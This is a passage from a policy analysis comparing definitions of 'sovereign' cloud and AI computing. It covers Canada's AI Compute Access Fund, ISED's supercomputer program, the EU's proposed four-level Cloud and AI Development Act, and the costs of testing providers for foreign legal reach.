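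Khan takes a similar view in Policy Options, where he defines sovereignty as "freedom from coercion, not technological self-sufficiency". He still wants Canada to back Cohere, so the two approaches overlap. They differ mainly on how much to pay for a Canadian supplier when a friendly foreign one would do.

Canada has begun to diversify its partners. At a summit in Montreal in late October, Canada and the European Union promised each other access to their cloud and AI markets, as Geist (2026) reported in *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 281*. This could give Canadian companies more choice of clouds and models, but it would do much less to widen their choice of chips. Europe makes only 9 percent of the world's microchips, mostly older kinds, so French and Canadian cloud providers are likely to be waiting for the same deliveries from Nvidia.

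An article in Policy Options suggests judging Canada by its capacity to "leave, switch, audit and endure". Officials could test this with exercises that would cost far less than a data centre and would show which dependencies are dangerous. For example, a hospital could turn off its main AI model for a day to see whether staff can carry on with another, and a cloud provider could try moving one customer's work from Nvidia's chips to AMD's.

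### Tenstorrent and the meaning of a Canadian supplier

Tenstorrent, an AI chip designer, might appeal to both camps as a home-grown company and an alternative to Nvidia. It started in Toronto in 2016 but moved its headquarters to the United States in 2023. It is now lobbying Ottawa for data centre funding and federal contracts (McIntyre, 2026, *Tenstorrent is lobbying Ottawa for data-centre funding and sovereign AI contracts*), and met Canadian officials five times in six months. It has computing equipment in data centres in Toronto and nearby Markham. In October it announced that it had raised US$1.5 billion at a valuation of US$6.2 billion.

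ISED's definition doesn't apply to chip suppliers, so it doesn't determine whether Tenstorrent is Canadian. A Canadian-owned cloud provider could use Tenstorrent's chips or Nvidia's and get the same 80 percent rate. If Tenstorrent itself sold computing, its American headquarters would make it hard to show "ultimate Canadian ownership and decision-making authority", whatever the nationality of its founders and engineers.

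Moving Tenstorrent's headquarters back to Toronto would help the company pass that test but wouldn't free it from American control. It would still need foreign factories, and the United States claims the power to restrict some chips made abroad with American technology. Tenstorrent publishes much of its software as open source, which may matter more to a Canadian buyer than where its headquarters are. If the company left Canada or stopped selling there, Canadian engineers could still maintain that software for the chips they already had.

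## Definitions that test for foreign legal control directly

Under ISED's definition, a Canadian-owned cloud company qualifies for the 80 percent rate even if an American court can order it to hand over its customers' data. To meet Geist's objection, ISED would need to add a condition about foreign orders. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has drafted several such conditions for the clouds that European public bodies use. ISED also raised the subject, in milder terms, with applicants to build a public supercomputer, months before it published the fund's definition.

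### The EU's four levels

On 3 June 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act*, which would sort cloud services into four "assurance levels" and limit what public bodies could buy. The proposal responds to a market in which three non-European companies have over 70 percent of sales and European providers' share fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022.

The criteria appear in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026):

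- **Level 1:** The provider has a company, machines and customer data in the EU. Foreigners may own it. The provider assesses itself.
- **Level 2:** Foreigners may still own the provider, but it must show that they can't reach customers' data, interrupt the service or make it enforce foreign sanctions. Its staff work in the EU. From this level up, an independent auditor checks the provider.
- **Level 3:** Nobody outside the EU may control the provider, unless the Commission has recognised the controlling country as an "associated third country". Staff must be EU citizens.
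- **Level 4:** Associated countries get no exception, and no foreign company may control the development of the provider's software.

Even the first level includes a small test of foreign law. A foreign-controlled provider must guarantee that its home country doesn't require it to report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. This condition seems aimed at China, which has such a reporting rule.

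The annexes are also much more specific than ISED about ownership. Auditors would trace a provider's shareholders up to the ultimate owners and get details of every holding of 5 percent or more. They would also look at vetoes, board appointments and loans that give a lender influence over strategy. A company with a large American investor would know what to show the auditor, but it would still face some uncertainty because the proposal doesn't set a percentage at which a holding becomes control.

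National governments would decide which level each public body needs. Within a year of the law entering into force, and every two years after that, they would have to identify the public activities that matter to public order in defence, policing, justice and sectors such as health, energy and transport. They would assign these level 2, 3 or 4 according to how sensitive the data is and how much harm foreign access or an interruption could do. Other public bodies would use level 1. A public body could depart from these rules if no suitable service existed, if a similar tender in the past year had attracted no suitable bids, or if the cost would be disproportionate.

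Private companies could assess their risks the same way but wouldn't have to, unless the Commission later extended the duty to critical sectors. A public hospital in Lyon might therefore need a level 3 cloud for its scans, while a start-up training a model on similar scans could choose any provider that privacy law allowed. The EU hasn't proposed to impose these levels on the kind of customer that Canada's fund supports.

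The proposal isn't law yet, because the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must both approve it. European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed it as in progress on 18 November. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that members of the Parliament want it to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help European companies grow. The rules would apply a year after the law entered into force, and public bodies could then take up to 12 months to change providers. If the law entered into force in mid-2027, some public bodies could still be changing providers in 2029, shortly before Canada's fund ends.

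### How the EU would treat its own companies' foreign business

Geist's objection concerns domestically owned providers that do business in the United States. Europe has these too, including OVHcloud. From level 2 up, a European provider with a foreign subsidiary would have to separate the two companies legally, technically and organisationally. The European Commission wants auditors to verify that the subsidiary's staff can't access European customers' data, have no administrator accounts on the European systems and can't instruct European staff to disclose anything. If a foreign government sent the subsidiary a request, the subsidiary would have to pass it to the European company, which would review it under EU law.

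If Canada copied this rule, Fundy Cloud, the hypothetical Halifax company with a subsidiary in Maine, would qualify only if the subsidiary's staff had no way to access the Halifax servers. An American judge would examine much the same facts to decide whether the subsidiary controls the Halifax data, so the rule matches the legal risk far better than an ownership test does.

But it covers only subsidiaries. A European provider could sell to Americans directly from Paris, or through a branch that isn't a separate company. It would then have no subsidiary to separate, but an American court could still have jurisdiction over it. The Bank of Nova Scotia was in that position in the 1980s.

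A Canadian version could require a provider to run its Canadian cloud through a company with no offices, staff or customers abroad. An American court with jurisdiction over that company's parent could still order the parent to get the data. Separation makes such orders harder to obtain and enforce, but can't guarantee that only Canadian courts have power over the data.

For foreign-owned clouds, the European Commission wants evidence that a provider would be "unable to comply, legally, technically and operationally" if a foreign government demanded customers' data. The law firm Pinsent Masons expects that the big global providers' existing services would probably satisfy levels 1 and 2. That looks optimistic for AI computing, because training a model requires readable data in the provider's machines unless the hardware protects it. The provider would also have to tell the customer about every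 foreign request and confirm that it had refused, but an American secrecy order could forbid it to tell anyone.

Level 4 creates a different problem for AI because it bars foreign companies from controlling how the software develops. Nvidia controls its CUDA software, so on a plain reading a cloud that relied on CUDA couldn't reach level 4. The provider could still use Nvidia chips, because the assurance criteria exclude hardware. ICLE's *Europe's Sovereignty Stack*, an issue brief from a law and economics research centre, objects that this much insulation from foreign law and suppliers "is not realistically available" for the services Europe most needs, and this is probably true of advanced AI computing.

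### Whether Canada could become an associated country

Associated status would let Canadian-controlled providers apply for level 3, which, as Geist notes, should be secure enough for EU classified information. A country would have to meet six conditions. Canada's prospects look mixed:

| Condition in the EU proposal | Canada's likely position |
|---|---|
| The EU has found its privacy protection adequate | Met since 2001 for companies under federal privacy law |
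| No power over providers that conflicts with EU limits on foreign access to data | Doubtful, given Canadian production orders |
| No power to make providers disrupt service or enforce sanctions that European law doesn't accept | Uncertain, because Canada has its own sanctions laws |
| No measures that impede the supply of advanced technology | Probably met, depending on how the EU treats export controls |
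| An open market for EU cloud services | Mostly met, but EU-owned clouds can't earn the fund's higher rate |
| Equal access to public cloud contracts | At risk where federal buyers favour Canadian-owned clouds |

The condition on access to data is the hardest to meet. It refers to the EU's Data Act, under which a foreign order for non-personal data held in the EU is normally recognized only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. Without such an agreement, the foreign legal system must at least require orders to be specific, reasoned and proportionate, and let the provider challenge them in court.

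The RCMP bypassed Canada's treaty with France when it obtained the order against OVHcloud. The police wanted customer details, many of which would be personal data, but they can use the same power to demand business files. If a Canadian cloud company opened a data centre in Paris, a Canadian judge could even more easily order it to produce data stored there, since nobody could dispute the court's jurisdiction over the company. European officials would then face the problem that Canadians have with cloud companies based in Seattle. To satisfy them, Canada might have to promise that its police would use treaties to obtain data held in Europe.

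Geist objects to how much Canada would give up. Canada would have to keep its cloud market open to European companies and give them equal access to public contracts, which would restrict a "Buy Canadian" approach to sovereign clouds. Europe would in effect set the standard for Canadian privacy law, and could suspend the deal if it decided Canada no longer qualified. In return, Canadian companies could compete for sensitive European contracts, but most of the jobs would be in Europe, so Canada would gain mainly the profits. Level 4 would stay closed to Canadian-owned companies whatever Canada agreed to.

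Geist's criticism is strongest on these market conditions. The limit on police powers is less one-sided than it looks, because Canadians worried about American courts would like a similar promise from Washington. Canada would be inconsistent if it asked the United States to use the treaty for data in Halifax while Canadian police demanded data from France directly.

According to Geist, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, argues that no major technology-producing country meets all six conditions. The United States clearly doesn't, because the CLOUD Act conflicts with the limits on access to data, and the order that made Anthropic withdraw its Fable model would be hard to reconcile with the condition on advanced technology. The law firm William Fry notes that the withdrawal came nine days after the Commission unveiled its package. A literal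 reading of the conditions would also exclude nearly every other country, since most governments can impose sanctions and make their companies hand over evidence. The Commission would probably have to be lenient to admit any country, and its choice would then be partly political.

American companies would still have access to part of the market, since levels 1 and 2 are open to them. This may explain the conflicting reactions that FleishmanHillard's *Beyond the headlines* (2026) describes. An association for big American technology companies called the proposal "progressive market shutdown", while an article in Euractiv, a Brussels news outlet, described its provisions as "keen to keep Americans on side".

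Geist quotes a leaked draft of the joint statement for the Montreal summit on 30 October, in which Canada and the EU planned to align their rules on AI and digital services "through associated country status for Canada". In Canada and the European Union's *Joint Statement* (2026), the leaders promised to work together on digital infrastructure, including "trusted and sovereign cloud and compute infrastructure". According to Geist's podcast, they also promised each other access to their cloud and AI markets. Canada is not an associated country, because the Commission can't grant that status until the law exists.

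### ISED's other definition

ISED runs the Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program, which will pay up to about C$890 million for a public AI supercomputer. Applications closed on 1 June 2026, almost six months before the fund's new definition appeared. In the program guide, ISED defines sovereign infrastructure as "a Canadian-located, Canadian-governed system" in which "data residency, operational control, and decision-making authority and agency remain in Canada". It then sets four requirements:

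- **Data:** Canadian data must have "appropriate protections", and "Data is managed prioritizing data residency in Canada."
- **Infrastructure:** Canadian entities must own the main machines or control them by contract, and safeguards must "limit instances in which a foreign party can unilaterally restrict use or access".
- **Governance:** Decisions about components, users and purposes "must rest with Canadian institutions or organizations, not foreign vendors or governments".
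- **Supply chain:** Where possible, the builder should sign supply contracts that "maximize Canadian integration, installation, as well as support" and reduce the risk of being locked in to one supplier.

None of the four requirements mentions foreign court orders. The infrastructure requirement covers foreigners cutting off Canadians' access, but not foreigners gaining access themselves. The governance requirement comes closer, but it covers control over who may use the supercomputer, so a provider could copy files for an American court without breaching it.

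ISED's application form goes further by asking applicants to explain how "cross-border data access or legal issues will be identified, mitigated and managed". They should do this without burdening research that involves no sensitive data, and should keep separate environments for open research, industry and sensitive material such as health information. An applicant with a vague answer might still win, since the question isn't pass-or-fail. But ISED evidently knew that foreign legal access was worth asking about and that it mattered more for some kinds of data.

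ISED therefore has two standards for "sovereign" computing, and neither is stricter in every respect. A Canadian university could lease machines from an American company for the supercomputer if it controlled them by contract and showed how the arrangement met the requirements. That company's customers couldn't qualify for the fund's 80 percent rate, though Bell's customers probably could. ISED's four conditions wouldn't require Bell to explain how it would respond to an American order.

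Some of the difference is reasonable, because ISED will choose one builder for the supercomputer and can study its plans for months, while the fund may deal with hundreds of small contracts and needs simpler rules. But a provider could answer the question about cross-border access once for all its customers, so the number of contracts doesn't explain why the fund left that question out.

### A voluntary national standard

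Canada also has a digital sovereignty standard, CAN/DGSI 100-8, from the Digital Governance Standards Institute. Lexpert's *DGSI expands guidance for emerging technologies in revised national standard* reports that the second edition updates the requirements for managing "jurisdictional risk", overseeing outside suppliers and protecting critical digital assets. The edition also adds guidance on AI and a method for organisations to assess their own position.

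The institute separates national sovereignty from organisational sovereignty, a distinction the fund's definition blurs. Canada may benefit from more Canadian-owned clouds even if a particular hospital's records are no safer in one. The hospital has to consider its own legal risks, suppliers and ability to keep control of its data.

Such standards are normally voluntary unless a law, contract or funding rule requires them. ISED could require applicants with patient records to complete the assessment and submit the result. This would be cheaper than building an audit system like the EU's, though organisations may assess themselves too generously. Vass Bednar of the Canadian Shield Institute, who praised the fund's definition as the clearest yet, also supported the revised standard.

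### The definitions compared

| Definition | Location | Ownership | Decision-making | Foreign legal reach | Stricter for sensitive data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Compute Access Fund, 80% rate | Machines and data in Canada | Ultimately Canadian | Canadian, but undefined | No test | No |
| ISED's public supercomputer | System in Canada, with priority for data residency | Canadian ownership or control by contract | Canadian institutions | Applicants explain how they would manage it | Yes, as applicants propose |
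| CAN/DGSI 100-8 | Organisation assesses its infrastructure and data | Organisation assesses its suppliers | Organisation assesses its own control | Organisation must manage the risk | Special attention to critical assets |
| EU level 1 | EU, unless the customer requires otherwise | Any | No general bar on foreign control | Only rules on reporting software flaws | Lowest level |
| EU level 2 | EU, with exceptions for data if the customer requires them | Any | Foreign owners can't interfere with the service | Foreign-owned providers must prevent access; EU providers must separate foreign subsidiaries | Governments choose by risk |
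| EU level 3 | Same as level 2 | No foreign control, except from associated countries | EU control, or safeguards for associated countries | Same safeguards for associated countries; separate foreign subsidiaries | Governments choose by risk |
| EU level 4 | EU, with no exception for sensitive data | No foreign control | EU control, including over software | Separate foreign subsidiaries | For the most critical uses, such as defence |

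The fund is the only one of these with a strict ownership rule and no requirement about foreign law. At levels 3 and 4, the EU also excludes most foreign-controlled providers, but it adds separation rules for European companies because an ownership rule doesn't address their foreign subsidiaries.

### What a stricter test would cost

How many providers would lose the higher rate depends on how the definition is worded. A rule excluding providers with significant American business would rule out companies like Bell and Telus, which is Geist's catch-22. A separation rule would let the big companies remain eligible if they kept their American staff and systems away from Canadian data. That would make the catch-22 less severe, but the parent company could still receive an order.

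Separation would still cost money. If Fundy's Maine office looks after the Halifax servers at night, Fundy would need Canadian staff to do that work instead. Keeping one engineer on duty at all hours takes at least four full-time employees.

Audits would take the largest share of revenue from the smallest companies. Under the EU's proposal, providers seeking level 2 or above would pay for an audit and a review every year. If that cost C$200,000 a year in Canada, it would equal 10 percent of revenue for a provider with sales of C$2 million, but 0.4 percent for one with sales of C$50 million. A small company with no American business might have to raise its prices to cover an audit that a large company with more to prove could easily afford. ISED could avoid this by accepting a signed declaration from providers with no foreign business and auditing only the others. The EU proposes something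 similar at level 1, where small companies' own statements would count automatically.

The government would pay most of any price increase. If a C$1 million bill rose by 10 percent, a customer at the 80 percent rate would pay C$20,000 more and the government C$80,000 more. The roughly C$882 million left in the fund would buy about C$100 million less computing if prices were 10 percent higher, assuming all the money went to sovereign providers. Limiting the stricter test to calls that involve sensitive data would reduce this cost.

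Moving to another provider costs money too. In *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act*, the European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board gave an earlier version of the EU's impact assessment a negative opinion. It later let the proposal go ahead but asked officials to include migration costs in their summary of costs and benefits. Canadian start-ups would be partly protected because they could stay with an excluded provider and still claim 50 percent.

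After an audit, European authorities would have 60 days to assess a provider, and other countries would have another 60 to object. Canada would need only one authority, but it couldn't set up even a simplified version of this process before applications for the health call are due on 4 January. It could instead make passing the test a condition of later payments.

A stricter test would probably bring more complaints from U.S. officials, who already list Canadian data governance as a trade barrier. Calling the test a security measure wouldn't prevent them. European Parliament Research reports that several groups, mostly from outside the EU, consider the European proposal discriminatory even though its first two levels admit foreign-owned providers. Still, a test that Bell could fail and a German-owned cloud could pass would be easier to defend as data protection than one based on the owner's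 nationality.

ISED could also pay for ownership and data protection separately. Suppose customers of any provider in Canada got the basic 50 percent, plus 15 points if the provider was Canadian-owned and another 15 if it passed a test of foreign legal reach. Customers of Red River, the invented Canadian-owned company with no American business, would get 80 percent. Fundy's customers would get 65 percent until the company separated its Maine office from Halifax. Customers of Rhine, the German-owned company with no American business, would also get 65 percent if the test covered only American orders. Washington could still object to the 15 points for ownership, but European companies could qualify for a higher rate than they can now, which might help Canada meet the EU's demand for an open market.
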